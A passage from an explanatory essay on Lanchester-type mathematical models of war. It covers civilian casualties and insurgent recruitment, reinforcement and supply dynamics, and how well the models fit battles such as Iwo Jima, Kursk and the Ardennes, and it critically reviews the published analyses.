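If a third of the fire is aimed and 2 per cent of the population are militants, about 4 per cent of civilians die by the end of the campaign. Firing less per day with the same accuracy makes the campaign longer but kills as many civilians.

Kress and MacKay apply the formula to the war in Gaza. They take about 44,800 deaths reported by Palestinian sources up to mid-December 2024 and an Israeli estimate of 17,000 militants killed by August 2024, and infer that roughly a third of Israeli fire was accurately aimed. At that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy would reduce total civilian deaths by about 4.5 per cent. They call the figures highly uncertain and think the true accuracy may be lower. The model also assumes that untargeted fire falls evenly over the whole territory, although real attacks endanger mainly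 the people nearby.

#### When fire produces recruits

Civilian deaths may also drive others to join the insurgents. Suppose that a tenth of the government's fire is aimed and the rest is blind, that insurgents are still very few, and that every five civilians hit produce one recruit. Of 1,000 people hit, about 100 are insurgents and 900 are civilians, so the insurgents lose 100 members and gain 180. They keep growing until they make up about 7 per cent of the population, when blind fire hits enough of them for their total losses to match recruitment.

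Better aim helps against an insurgency, but doubling the fire does not, because it doubles both the insurgents' losses and their recruits. In this simple version, a small insurgency grows if each civilian hit produces more than μ/(1 − μ) recruits, where μ is the fraction of fire that is aimed. If a tenth of the fire is aimed, the insurgency needs more than one recruit for every nine civilians hit to grow. If a fifth is aimed, it needs more than one for every four, so an insurgency that gains one for every five dies out.

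Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard*, study a fuller model in which the government also receives reinforcements. According to Kress's 2014 review, they show that under reasonable assumptions a government with imperfect intelligence can never wipe out the insurgents by force, and can at best contain them. It can do so either by fighting at a low level, where a small shift in the balance of forces can quickly bring the government down, or by fighting at a high level, where its position is more stable.

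"Never" is too strong for the simple version above, in which an insurgency that attracts few recruits does die out. But that version favors the government by keeping its accuracy fixed, when a shrinking group probably becomes harder to find. The outcome depends heavily on how recruitment responds to harm, which is also the least certain part of these models.

Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki (2025), in *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare*, consider ways that insurgent recruitment might respond to civilian harm other than by rising steadily. Harm may provoke almost nobody until it passes a threshold, after which recruitment climbs steeply and then levels off as potential recruits run out. Recruitment may also peak and then fall, if communities turn against the insurgents or extreme violence cuts them off from each other. In these cases, the same war can settle into different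 outcomes depending on where it starts, and in some conditions a government can lose because it has increased its firepower. They also warn that the link between civilian casualties and radicalisation needs evidence from actual conflicts, which the mathematics cannot supply.

### When a hidden force has to show itself

Hiding lets a small force wear down a larger one, but it does not let it take or defend a town. In the running example, 300 hidden fighters can match about 550 regulars in the open. If the same 300 leave cover to storm a post, 90 defenders hidden as well as the 300 had been can match them. Regulars can also lay ambushes, which Deitchman considered a powerful tool against guerrillas.

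Schaffer limited his models to the stage of an insurgency in which guerrillas fight in small groups and give up ground when pressed. In the next stage of Mao Zedong's theory of guerrilla war, they take the offensive with larger and more conventional forces. They then need the numbers or weapons to win an open battle, and they crowd together into the kind of target that made artillery decisive in Schaffer's skirmishes.

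Insurgents who settle in known strongholds also let the government choose where to fight, even if it still cannot see individual fighters. Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009), in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents*, ask which strongholds the government should attack if it values the lives of soldiers and civilians equally. Suppose there are ten strongholds, each of which will kill 100 civilians if left alone, and each of which 100 soldiers can just destroy if all of them die doing so. A government with 1,000 soldiers does best to attack seven, in which case 286 soldiers and 300 civilians die. Attacking all ten would save every civilian but kill all 1,000 soldiers.

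## Supply, distance and reinforcement

Most of the fights described so far begin with both forces already on the battlefield. Real armies have to travel there first, and they shrink on the way as vehicles break down, men fall ill and units stay behind to guard roads and depots. Once the fighting starts, new units arrive to replace the losses. In a long war, these reinforcements can matter more than the forces each side started with.

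### Strength at a distance

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding gave the name "loss-of-strength gradient" to the decline in a country's military power with distance from its home base. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) reproduces his diagram, which places two countries on a line and shows the power of each sloping down from its base.

Suppose country A has 100 units at its capital and country B has 80 at its own, 1,000 miles away. Each loses 5 units for every 100 miles its army travels. A can bring only 50 units to B's capital, so B is safe there. The two are equally strong 700 miles from A's capital, where each can field 65 units.

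If better transport cuts the loss to 1 unit per 100 miles, A can bring 90 units to B's capital and is the stronger side everywhere. B is safe at home only while A would lose more than its 20-unit lead on the journey. Distance therefore protects weak countries from strong ones, and better transport removes that protection. A base near the enemy has the same effect, because troops stationed there have only the last stretch to travel.

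Boulding soon decided that the gradient had become much less important, because moving an army cost far less than it once had and aircraft and missiles could strike from a great distance. Critics reply that the change is temporary, because rivals compete to control transport routes. They also point out that armies still depend on slow, heavy shipments. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, ships carried about 85 per cent of the dry cargo sent to the region. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that scholars who leave out the gradient misjudge two countries' relative strength.

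Both sides of this argument can be right about different weapons. A missile loses little of its force by crossing an ocean, but an armoured division sent overseas needs fuel, spare parts and food for as long as it stays there.

### What losses on the way cost

Under the square law, a force that delivers 70 per cent of its units to the battle has 0.7², or 49 per cent, of its full strength. The table shows what happens when 1,000 men set out to attack 800 equally effective defenders.

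| Attackers who arrive | Share of original strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 600 attackers survive |
| 900 | 81% | 412 attackers survive |
| 800 | 64% | Both sides are destroyed |
| 700 | 49% | 387 defenders survive |
| 500 | 25% | 624 defenders survive |

Losing 30 per cent of its men on the road turns the attacker's clear victory into a clear defeat. To make up for the loss, the attacker has to send 43 per cent more men or make each man about twice as effective. Under the linear law, the same loss would reduce the force's strength by only 30 per cent.

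An army that loses a fixed percentage of its men per mile loses half its strength in half the distance it takes to lose half its men. If it loses 10 per cent of its remaining men every 100 miles, its numbers halve after about 660 miles and its strength after about 330.

The square law squares a force's numbers but not its effectiveness, so fatigue and ammunition shortages that lower effectiveness weaken a force less than losing the same percentage of its men. If all 1,000 men arrive but fight only 70 per cent as well, the force keeps 70 per cent of its strength and still wins, with about 290 survivors. A commander who must either leave 300 men behind or bring everyone on short supplies may therefore do better to bring everyone, at least for a brief fight.

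Distance can also make a force arrive in parts, which the enemy can defeat one at a time. In an example from MacKay, 2,000 men who arrive together beat 1,000 defenders who are three times as effective, but lose if they arrive in two groups of 1,000.

### Units that arrive but cannot fight

Some units that reach the battle cannot fight because the road is too narrow or there isn't enough fuel and ammunition for all of them. Atkinson and colleagues ask what a commander in this position should want most. Their result follows from the strength formula for a narrow front, 2FN − F², where N is the total number of units and F is the number that can fight at once. The table applies the formula to a force of ten tanks.

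| Change | Strength if 3 of 10 can fight | Strength if 6 of 10 can fight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 84 |
| One extra tank in reserve | 57 | 96 |
| Room for one more of the ten to fight | 64 | 91 |
| One extra tank that joins the fight | 72 | 105 |

When fewer than half of the tanks can fight at once, making room for one more to fight helps more than adding one to the reserve, but when more than half can, adding to the reserve helps more. This assumes that the enemy can tell live tanks from wrecks. If he cannot, adding to the reserve is always better.

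Atkinson and colleagues conclude that, whatever the numbers, a commander should send a new tank straight into action if he can. This advice suits a single battle in a known place. On a long front, a defender who does not know where the enemy will attack may have to keep some units back to meet the main attack.

#### Ein-A-Tinna

A historical example is the battle of Ein-A-Tinna in Lebanon in 1982. An Israeli battalion of 30 tanks was driving in single file along a winding mountain road towards a village its officers believed to be empty. About six Syrian tanks knocked out the first Israeli tank as it rounded a horseshoe bend. They then hit the second and third tanks as each took the lead, and the Israeli commander withdrew.

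All six Syrian tanks could fire, while only one Israeli tank could fire back. The formula still gives the Israelis a strength of 59 and the Syrians 36, so at equal effectiveness the Israelis would eventually have won, losing 18 tanks. The narrow road explains why the Israelis' losses were so heavy, but they were defeated either because their commander would not accept losing that many tanks or because the Syrians were better protected than the formula assumes.

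### Steady reinforcement

To include reinforcement, suppose that P new units reach side A each week and Q reach side B. Reinforcements can be recruits, repaired tanks or, in a conflict between AI systems, new copies of a system. A steady flow keeps the mathematics simple, though real reinforcements may arrive in bursts, as American troops did on Iwo Jima in 1945.

Each side also loses units to causes other than the enemy, such as breakdown, sickness and lack of fuel. Let u be the share of its units that A loses in this way each week, and v the same share for B. The aimed-fire equations become:

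dA/dt = P − βB − uA

dB/dt = Q − αA − vB

The two forces are in balance when neither is changing, so that uA + βB = P and αA + vB = Q. Solving this pair gives the balance point:

A = (vP − βQ) ÷ (uv − αβ)

B = (uQ − αP) ÷ (uv − αβ)

A balance is stable if the forces return to it after a disturbance. Write x for the number of units by which A exceeds its balance, and y for the same excess on side B. Subtracting the balance from the equations removes P and Q:

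dx/dt = −βy − ux

dy/dt = −αx − vy

If A stays x units above its balance for a long time, its extra fire pushes B down until B is (α/v)x below its own balance. B's weaker fire then allows A to settle (β/u)(α/v)x above its balance. If αβ/(uv) is less than 1, this new excess is smaller than x, and the forces move back towards the balance. If αβ/(uv) is more than 1, the disturbance grows.

The exact solution confirms the argument. Disturbances change in proportion to e^(λt), where λ solves

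λ² + (u + v)λ + (uv − αβ) = 0

Both solutions are negative, so that every disturbance dies out, only if uv is greater than αβ.

Losses to breakdown and sickness help produce a balance because they fall more heavily on the larger army. Under the square law, a side that gains a lead also suffers less from enemy fire, so the lead grows. The balance is stable when breakdown and sickness shrink a lead faster than combat widens it.

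#### A worked calculation

In an invented example with α = β = 0.1 and P = Q = 30, each unit destroys one enemy unit every ten weeks and each side receives 30 new units a week.

If u = v = 0.2, then uv is 0.04, which is greater than αβ (0.01), so the balance is stable. The formula gives a balance of 100 units on each side. If u = v = 0.05, then uv is 0.0025, which is less than αβ, so the balance, now 200 units on each side, is unstable. In the table, side A starts both wars 40 units ahead.

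| Week | A and B when u = v = 0.2 | A and B when u = v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 and 80 | 220 and 180 |
| 10 | 107 and 93 | 233 and 167 |
| 20 | 103 and 97 | 254 and 146 |
| 30 | 101 and 99 | 290 and 110 |
| 40 | 100 and 100 | 348 and 52 |

The weapons and reinforcements are the same in both wars, but the lead halves about every seven weeks in the first and doubles about every 14 weeks in the second. B loses its last unit in week 47 of the second war. It would still lose all its units in that war if it started only four behind, with 198 against 202, though this would take 92 weeks.

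#### When one side receives more

The two forces can be unequal in a stable balance. If A receives 40 units a week in the first war while B still receives 30, the forces settle at 167 and 67, so a supply advantage of one third gives A two and a half times as many units as B. If A receives twice as many reinforcements as B, B's force shrinks towards zero, even though uv is still greater than αβ. A lasting stalemate requires both a stable balance and reinforcements that are not too unequal.

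In the unstable war, an extra ten reinforcements a week for A offset a starting deficit of 200 units. If A starts with 150 units against B's 300 but receives 40 reinforcements a week to B's 30, it eventually wins. Without the extra ten a week, it would quickly lose.

### Reinforcements between battles

*Battling with Lanchester's equations in the classroom* (2022) models a war as a series of battles, with reinforcements arriving between them. If each side receives the same number every time, one side always wins the war unless the forces start exactly on a dividing line. This agrees with the equations above, because without losses to breakdown or sickness, uv is zero and the balance is unstable.

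A single reinforcement can let the losing side win, and the earlier it arrives, the smaller it can be. In the unstable war in the table, side B needs just over 40 extra units to take the lead in week 0, 66 in week 10 and 179 in week 30. *Battling with Lanchester's equations in the classroom* adds that reinforcement works best if the enemy notices it too late to respond with their own reserves.

The result changes when an army receives more replacements the smaller it is. Suppose that each unit destroys 0.1 enemy units per battle, and that after each battle a side receives 30 new units if none of its own survive, falling steadily to zero if 60 survive. Each side then settles at about 55 units before each battle, loses five or six and receives the same number back, so the war continues indefinitely unless the rules change or one side gives up.

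In *The solution of Lanchester's equations with inter-battle reinforcement strategies*, McCartney (2022) also tried making reinforcements depend on the square of the number of survivors. This can produce a stalemate too, but it can also make the forces rise and fall chaotically. The starting force sizes that lead to victory for each side then form a fractal pattern, so a tiny change in them can change the winner. The two equations for constant reinforcement never behave this way. Forecasts of a long war may therefore depend as much on how governments respond to losses as on how well their soldiers shoot.

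### Why major wars last so long

Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, reaches the same pair of equations by a different route. He ignores breakdown and sickness, and assumes instead that a country's economy and population can support only a limited number of troops at the front. The country replaces a fixed share of the shortfall in each period:

reinforcements = u × (ceiling − A)

This equals P − uA when P is u times the ceiling. The first war in the worked calculation therefore also describes two countries that can each support 150 units and replace a fifth of any shortfall every week. A stalemate can arise because growth slows as an army approaches its limit, even without losses to disease or bad maintenance.

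Bellany thinks that stalemate is the normal condition of modern war and that this explains why so many major wars lasted longer than their planners expected. In a stalemate, losses mount at a steady rate, and eventually the side that values victory less, relative to its losses, has reason to settle. His main evidence is John Voevodsky's data on five wars, from the American Civil War to Vietnam. In each, the forces at the front grew quickly at first and then levelled off.

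Bellany also used British and French figures from the First World War to estimate that a soldier put 0.32 enemy soldiers permanently out of action per year, and that a country replaced 45 per cent of its shortfall per year. If both sides had these rates, αβ/(uv) was about 0.5, well within the stable range.

This estimate depends on a doubtful shortcut. Bellany assumes the British and French armies start with 2 million men and level off at 5 million, but he calculates their size after 1.3 years with a formula for armies that start from almost nothing. Including the initial 2 million changes the rates to about 0.40 and 0.37, which makes the balance slightly unstable. *War Duration*, a set of lecture notes on the model, points out that Voevodsky found the levelling-off on each side separately, while Bellany derives it only for the two armies combined, and only if they fight and reinforce equally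 well.

These figures do not show that steady reinforcement caused the long deadlock on the Western Front. Trenches probably also contributed, because they reduce α and β, which makes it easier for uv to exceed αβ.

### Attacking the enemy's supplies

Bellany argues that when a front is stable, either side can with little risk shift some effort from it to attacking the enemy's railways, ports, factories and alliances.

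Suppose that in the first war of the worked calculation, A's bombing cuts the share of B's shortfall that B can replace each week from 0.2 to 0.1. The balance moves from 100 units each to 150 for A and none for B. Halving the number of troops that B's economy can support has the same effect. B's soldiers shoot as well as before, but B now loses them faster than it can replace them.

Bellany applies this to the Gulf War of 1990–91, when an embargo and weeks of bombing cut Iraq's ability to resupply its army before the ground attack began. Distance limited both sides' supplies in the Falklands War of 1982, which was also short. The examples fit the model but do not test it, because the American-led coalition also had much better weapons at the front. *War Duration* notes that other readers might draw different conclusions from the same equations.

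#### Fighters or supply units first

Within a single battle, a commander has to decide whether to fire at enemy fighters or at the units that supply them. *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) models a Blue force facing several Red forces, each with its own supply units, which do not shoot. As Blue destroys the supply units, the effectiveness of the Red fighters falls steadily from a high value, h, to a low value, l.

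Nguyen and colleagues give each target a "threatening rate". For Red fighters it is

Blue's effectiveness against fighters × h

For their supply units it is

Blue's effectiveness against supply units × (h − l) × fighters ÷ supply units

Blue fires at the target with the highest rate until it is gone, then recalculates the rates. Destroying one supply unit slightly weakens every fighter who depends on it, so supply units make the best targets when a few of them support many fighters.

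In one of their examples, 350 Blue units fight two Red forces of 120 and 150, supplied by 50 and 40 units respectively. If Blue follows the rule, it destroys the second force's supply units first, then the whole of the first force, then the rest of the second, and about 138 Blue units survive. If Blue starts with the first force's supply units, it loses the battle. In *Optimizing fire allocation in a NCW-type model*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020) find that when one force has several kinds of supply unit, Blue can lose by attacking the wrong kind first, even when it would have won by ignoring supplies altogether.

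The rule selects the target whose destruction reduces enemy fire fastest at that moment, but this choice is not always best for the whole battle. In one example, 120 Blue units fight 100 Red fighters. Blue's effectiveness is 0.1 against every target, while Red's is 0.1 with full supplies and 0.04 with none.

| Red supply trucks | Blue survivors, fighters first | Blue survivors, trucks first |
|---|---|---|
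| 20 | 66 | 87 |
| 50 | 66 | 58 |

The rule recommends attacking the trucks in both cases, but with 50 trucks Blue loses eight more units this way, because all 100 Red fighters keep shooting while Blue destroys the trucks. For one Red force with one kind of supply unit, replacing h with h + l in the rate for fighters makes the same formulas give the order that saves the most Blue units. The original rule is therefore correct only if fighters without supplies are harmless. With several Red forces the mistake can be worse. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, their own equations show that Blue loses under the recommended order and narrowly wins under a different one.

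### Guadalcanal

The fight for Guadalcanal, an island in the south-west Pacific, shows how supply can decide a real campaign. American forces landed there in August 1942. According to *Reduced to Starvation* (Haley, 2023), both sides fought at the end of long, fragile supply lines, and the nearest major Japanese base was at Rabaul, hundreds of miles away.

The outcome was uncertain for almost four months. *Crisis in the Pacific, August--November 1942*, a chapter of an official history, describes repeated Japanese attempts to drive the Americans off the island. Air and naval battles in mid-November ended the uncertainty by giving the Allies control of the air. The Americans could then bring in troops and food much more easily than the Japanese, who relied on night runs by fast ships that the Americans called the Tokyo Express.

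*The Situation in December*, from another official history, puts American strength at almost 40,000 before the first Marine division left in December, against about 25,000 Japanese. By early January, according to the history website Weapons and Warfare, there were 58,000 Americans and fewer than 20,000 Japanese. The force ratio rose from 1.6 to about 3 before the Americans began a general offensive on 10 January. With equally effective men on both sides, the American advantage under the square law would have grown from about 2.6 to more than 8.

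Fighting on land caused only part of this change. Fresh American troops kept arriving, while the Japanese lost many men to disease and hunger. In the reinforcement equations, the Americans had a high P, and the Japanese had a low Q and a high v. Hunger must also have made the surviving Japanese soldiers less effective, which a count of men leaves out.

The number of troops each side had on Guadalcanal depended on its ability to deliver men and food, and by the end the Americans outnumbered the Japanese. The campaign is therefore not a case of a small, well-supplied army beating a large, hungry one. At the end of December 1942, before the January offensive had begun, Tokyo decided to give up the island, and Japanese ships took off the survivors in January and February 1943.

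## What recorded battles show

For most campaigns, including Guadalcanal, historians know how many men each side had on only a few dates. This makes Lanchester's laws hard to test, because the starting and final numbers of a single battle fit any of them. Suppose 1,000 men fight 500 and each side loses 200. Under the linear law, the two sides were equally effective. Under the square law, the smaller force was 2.25 times as effective as the larger, and under the logarithmic law, the larger was 2.3 times as effective as the smaller. Determining which law is right would require an independent measure of effectiveness.

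Daily figures for both sides would narrow the choice, but few battles have them. MacKay thinks this is to be expected, because the laws describe constant slaughter, during which nobody keeps careful records, while good records tend to come from a string of small engagements. An analyst then has to add such engagements together or compare battles that differ in many ways, and both methods can mislead.

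### Adding and comparing battles

Suppose ten aircraft on each side meet in a fight where each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the product of the two numbers. Ten such fights in a day produce ten times as many sorties (flights by one aircraft) and ten times as many losses as one fight. In a single fight of 100 against 100, each side would lose aircraft a hundred times as fast as in a fight of ten against ten. Someone who has only the daily totals would see losses rise in proportion to the number of sorties, whatever happens inside each fight.

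*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) explains how adding fights together affects the exponents. When both sides have the same exponent, it stays the same, though the figures become noisier. When the exponents differ, adding fights together usually pulls them towards each other without changing their average. In fights that follow the mixed law, for example, daily totals could suggest an exponent of about 1.5 for both sides instead of 2 for one and 1 for the other.

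Robert Helmbold, one of Osipov's translators, coined the term "constant fallacy" for a different mistake, comparing battles as if the soldiers in all of them were equally effective. Outnumbered commanders tend to fight only when they have better troops or positions, so such a comparison can even make extra men look harmful. If each soldier in an army outnumbered four to one is eight times as effective as an enemy soldier, the larger army at first loses two men for each man it hits, even though the battle obeys the square law.

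### Iwo Jima

The square law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima, a small Japanese-held island that American forces invaded in February 1945. J. H. Engel fitted the law to the battle in 1954. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated his calculation and compared the square law with alternatives.

The Americans started with 54,000 men, and 6,000 more arrived on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth. They faced 21,500 Japanese, of whom almost none remained after 36 days. The Americans recorded their casualties every day, but no daily figures exist for the Japanese. Engel therefore divided total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths, and found that each American caused an average of 0.0106 Japanese losses per day. He used this rate to calculate how many Japanese were left each day, and from those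 numbers estimated that each Japanese soldier caused 0.0544 American losses per day. A Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as an American, which is plausible for men fighting from caves and concrete bunkers.

Engel judged by eye that his curve matched the record. Stymfal measured the match with R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. He used a computer to search for the best-fitting version of each law. R² was 0.994 for the square law, 0.941 for the logarithmic law and 0.903 for the linear law. When he let the powers p and q vary freely, the best fit was p = 1.05 and q = 0, which is almost exactly the square law.

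No other recorded battle between humans fits the square law so well, but the test was easy to pass. Stymfal compared the models with the number of Americans in action and gave every model the dates and sizes of the landings. Those 19,000 extra men produced much of the rise and fall in the numbers, so any model with a roughly sensible loss rate was bound to follow the curve. A wide range of other values of p and q also gave scores above 0.99.

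Engel calculated the daily Japanese numbers from the law he was testing, so they do not test it. Johnson (1989), in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice*, also reports the objection that Engel used the same data to set each side's effectiveness and to check the result. Robert Samz repeated the work in 1972 with a different timetable for the landings, and the square law fitted just as well. When Stymfal calculated Japanese effectiveness separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although the law assumes that it stays constant.

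### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two databases give daily figures for both sides, which the Iwo Jima records lack. One covers the Ardennes campaign, which began when Germany attacked the Americans in December 1944. The other covers 15 days of the battle of Kursk, where Germany attacked the Soviet army in July 1943.

Analysts have drawn different conclusions from the same Ardennes records. Bracken, who introduced the general equations with powers p and q, used ten days of the campaign and favoured the linear law. Hartley used all 32 days and found something between the linear and logarithmic laws. Fricker also used the whole campaign, added aircraft flights, and concluded in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. According to Stymfal, Fricker's best fit had p = 0 and q = 3. Taken literally, this fit means that an army that doubled its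 numbers would suffer eight times the losses, however many enemies it faced.

Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005) returned to the square law in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, adding one variable for which side was attacking and another for when the roles changed. With enough added variables, almost any of the laws can fit the data from a single campaign.

A good fit to one battle is weak support for a law, because the analyst sets each side's effectiveness after seeing the losses and often chooses which days and units to count. Bracken's equations have five adjustable numbers, and his ten days of data supplied only 20 daily loss figures. A more demanding test would set the numbers from one battle and use them to predict another.

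#### What improved the fits at Kursk

At Kursk the result depends heavily on which soldiers the analyst counts. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, separated the units that were fighting from those waiting or out of contact. The equations fitted the fighting units considerably better, and the linear law did best. The table gives R² for this and related work, as reported in *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010). These scores are for losses, which are harder to match than the total strengths at Iwo Jima.

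| Data from Kursk | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without singling out the units in action | About 0.1 | About 0.1 | About 0.1 |
| Units in action only | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Units in action, with the battle split into four phases | About 0.8 | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |

The first row comes from Lucas and Turkes's *Fitting Lanchester equations to the battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (2004). They found that many versions of the equations fitted about equally well, and that no law with constant effectiveness fitted very well.

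The other two rows come from Lucas and Dinges, *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (2004), which split the battle into four phases: the German attack on prepared defences, the attack on hastily built ones, the defence against Soviet counter-attacks and the withdrawal. This raised the scores of all three laws to about 0.8. But a model that ignored force sizes and used only the average losses in each phase also scored 0.8. The equations added almost nothing once an analyst knew who was attacking and what defences they faced.

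The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) concludes that the equations failed the tests at Kursk and in the Ardennes. That is a fair conclusion about the simple laws with fixed effectiveness, but the tests do not show that numbers have no effect. Two weeks of fighting includes too few changes in numbers to separate their effect from that of everything else that changed.

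#### Soldiers and bullets

Pincombe and his co-authors tested the laws on the Battle of Kursk and found that the ratio of Soviet to German losses rose with the ratio of Soviet to German soldiers, with a correlation of 0.70. The logarithmic law predicts this rise, while the square law predicts a fall. Each side's losses seemed to depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's.

L. R. Speight suggested that planning could produce this pattern, because commanders send more men where they expect heavier losses. Pincombe and colleagues reply that planning could imitate the logarithmic law only if the real losses followed a mixture of the other two. This reply isn't convincing, because if a commander doubles his force whenever he expects to lose twice as many men, and his forecasts are good, his losses will be proportional to his own numbers whatever law governs the fighting.

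Their most useful finding is that Soviet losses followed how much the Germans fired. When they multiplied the tonnage of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day by the number of Soviet soldiers in action, the product had a correlation of 0.89 with daily Soviet losses. The linear law would predict this if tonnage measures the amount of fire. But from the fourth day to the fourteenth, the tonnage had no relation to the number of German soldiers.

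All of Lanchester's fire equations assume that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots. If this is false even for units in action, changing the exponent can't fix an equation that measures fire by the number of soldiers. This problem would explain why the equations fit so poorly, but eleven days of data from one battle are too few to show how common it is.

#### Newer models

Researchers are still fitting new equations to the same battles. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) presents a model that fits the daily strengths of both armies at Kursk, and of the Americans at Iwo Jima, more closely than the square law does. This is a modest achievement, because the model's inputs again include reinforcements, and the square law fit the data on units in action at Kursk worse than the other two laws did.

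*The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* mentions that analysts have also applied Lanchester's model to the war in Ukraine. Testing the model on a war is harder than applying it, because a test would need reliable daily strengths and losses for both sides. Armies have strong reasons to hide or distort those figures while they are still fighting.

### Collections of battles

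Analysts can also estimate the exponent from many battles at once by plotting the exchange ratio against the force ratio on logarithmic scales and measuring the slope. In 1962 Daniel Willard applied this method to 1,088 battles fought between 1618 and 1905. Helmbold later did the same for 92 battles. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, used 60 engagements in Italy from 1943 and 1944, and Johnson used 157 mock battles from the US Army's National Training Center.

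| Collection | Number of battles | Slope | Exponent (slope + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willard | 1,088 | −0.27 to −0.87, typically −0.5 | 0.1 to 0.7, typically 0.5 |
| Helmbold | 92 | −0.37 | 0.6 |
| Fain | 60 | −0.59 | 0.4 |
| Johnson | 157 | −0.91 | 0.1 |

All four slopes are negative, so every exponent is below 1. With Willard's typical value, an army that outnumbers its enemy four to one loses twice as many men as the enemy, but half the proportion of its force. Willard found this disconcerting, because under Lanchester's equations it would mean troops become deadlier as they suffer casualties. He concluded that the equations do not describe large battles.

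Fain had expected better results from her engagements because most lasted only two or three days and so contained fewer lulls. Yet the force ratio explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the exchange ratio. She then replaced numbers with scores for "combat power", which covered weapons, terrain, weather, defences and sometimes morale and leadership. The slope changed to 0.47, which gives an exponent of about 1.5, but the scores still explained only about 9 per cent of the variation. Historians also knew how the troops had performed when they assigned some of these scores, so the improvement is partly circular.

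The constant fallacy affects all these collections. About half of Willard's battles were sieges or attacks on fortified positions, and a similar share of Fain's involved prepared or fortified defences. Even if every battle followed the square law, armies that were outnumbered four to one but eight times as effective as their opponents would produce Willard's typical slope. The negative slopes therefore cannot disprove the square law, but they do rule out applying it with only the number of soldiers, as if all troops and positions were equal.

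Helmbold also devised an "advantage parameter" to measure one side's superiority over the other. As Horwood and colleagues point out, the parameter varies with the losses each side has suffered so far. It can describe how a battle went, but unlike Lanchester's effectiveness, it is not a fixed property of the troops.

H. K. Weiss's study of the American Civil War gives Lanchester more support. According to Johnson, Weiss found that in small battles the side with more men tended to have relatively fewer casualties, as the square law predicts. The logarithmic pattern appeared only in battles with more than about 15,000 men on each side. In a small battle, a larger share of the soldiers can probably see and reach the enemy.

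#### Mock battles in the desert

Johnson's data, from the National Training Center in California, avoid some of the usual problems. Soldiers and vehicles there carry lasers and sensors, and a network of relay stations records who has hit whom. Johnson thought the open desert came close to Lanchester's conditions, since crews can aim at individual targets and know when they have hit one. The force ratio explained 48 per cent of the variation in the exchange ratio, far more than in Fain's battles, but the relationship ran in the direction that the logarithmic law predicts.

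He blames suppression, where fire stops soldiers from observing, shooting or moving even when it doesn't hit them, and poor control over who shoots at what. Both probably matter in real battles, but the exercise results have two simpler explanations. First, some units attacked and others defended, and an attacker usually brings more vehicles and exposes them more. Second, a side can't lose more vehicles than it has. If both sides lose most of their vehicles, their losses have to be roughly proportional to their starting numbers, which gives a slope near −1 under any law.

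#### Force ratios and victory

Lawrence, whose 871 battles and engagements gave no support to the three-to-one rule, plotted the ratio of attackers to defenders against the ratio of attackers' losses to defenders' losses. He describes the plots as mostly noise and says any curve through the points would have to be a hyperbola. The square law predicts this shape for armies of constant quality. But two unrelated ratios can produce a similar plot, with most battles near the corner of the graph, a few extreme in one ratio, and hardly any extreme in both.

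Some casualty figures have little to do with attrition. Lawrence's most extreme case, which he left off the graph, is the battle of Tippermuir in Scotland in 1644. A Royalist army routed a force of Covenanter militia that lost about 3,000 men. The Royalists had one casualty, who was said to have wounded himself.

Hickman (2023), in *Butcher's Bills*, studied whether larger armies win, rather than how many men they lose, in 945 engagements between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815. These included skirmishes and sieges as well as famous battles. Each one-point increase in the force ratio, for instance from 1 to 2, raised the odds of a better French result by about 29 per cent. Having Napoleon in command multiplied the odds by five. But numbers, Napoleon's presence and four other factors together explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in results.

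Hickman also reports that larger forces suffered relatively heavier casualties, but this result is unreliable. He defines the force ratio in one place as enemy numbers divided by French numbers and in another as the reverse. Under either definition, one of his results, on victory or on casualties, means the opposite of what he says. His averages fit French numbers divided by enemy numbers, under which larger French forces had relatively lighter losses, as most of the laws would predict.

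Results from other collections differ on how much numbers help. Hickman cites Sean Clark's study of 618 major battles throughout recorded history, divided into eight periods. Superior numbers were decisive in most battles only in the twentieth century. This fits Lanchester's contrast between ancient and modern war, but twentieth-century armies also differed in transport, supply and industrial support, so long-range fire may not be the reason.

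### Air combat

Horwood and colleagues tested Lanchester's expectation about air fighting by estimating a separate exponent for each side from its sorties and losses. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, the exponent was 0.8 for the Royal Air Force and 1.3 for the German Luftwaffe. In the Pacific War, it was 1.3 for the Americans and 0.9 for the Japanese.

All four values are well below 2. Taken at face value, the German figure means that doubling a force multiplied its fighting strength by about 2.5, compared with 4 under the square law. Splitting a German force into two halves that fought separately would have made it 19 per cent weaker overall. The RAF's exponent is below 1, so splitting its force in the same way would have made it 15 per cent stronger.

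The force ratio explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in the exchange ratio in both campaigns. In a talk published by the University of Oxford, MacKay reported that the size of the fight explained more, nearly 20 per cent in the Battle of Britain and 30 per cent in the Pacific, and that defenders did worse in larger fights. The mixed law predicts this when defenders can choose when to appear. Attackers are easy to find because they have to fly to a known target, while each extra defender in the air gives them one more aircraft to shoot at.

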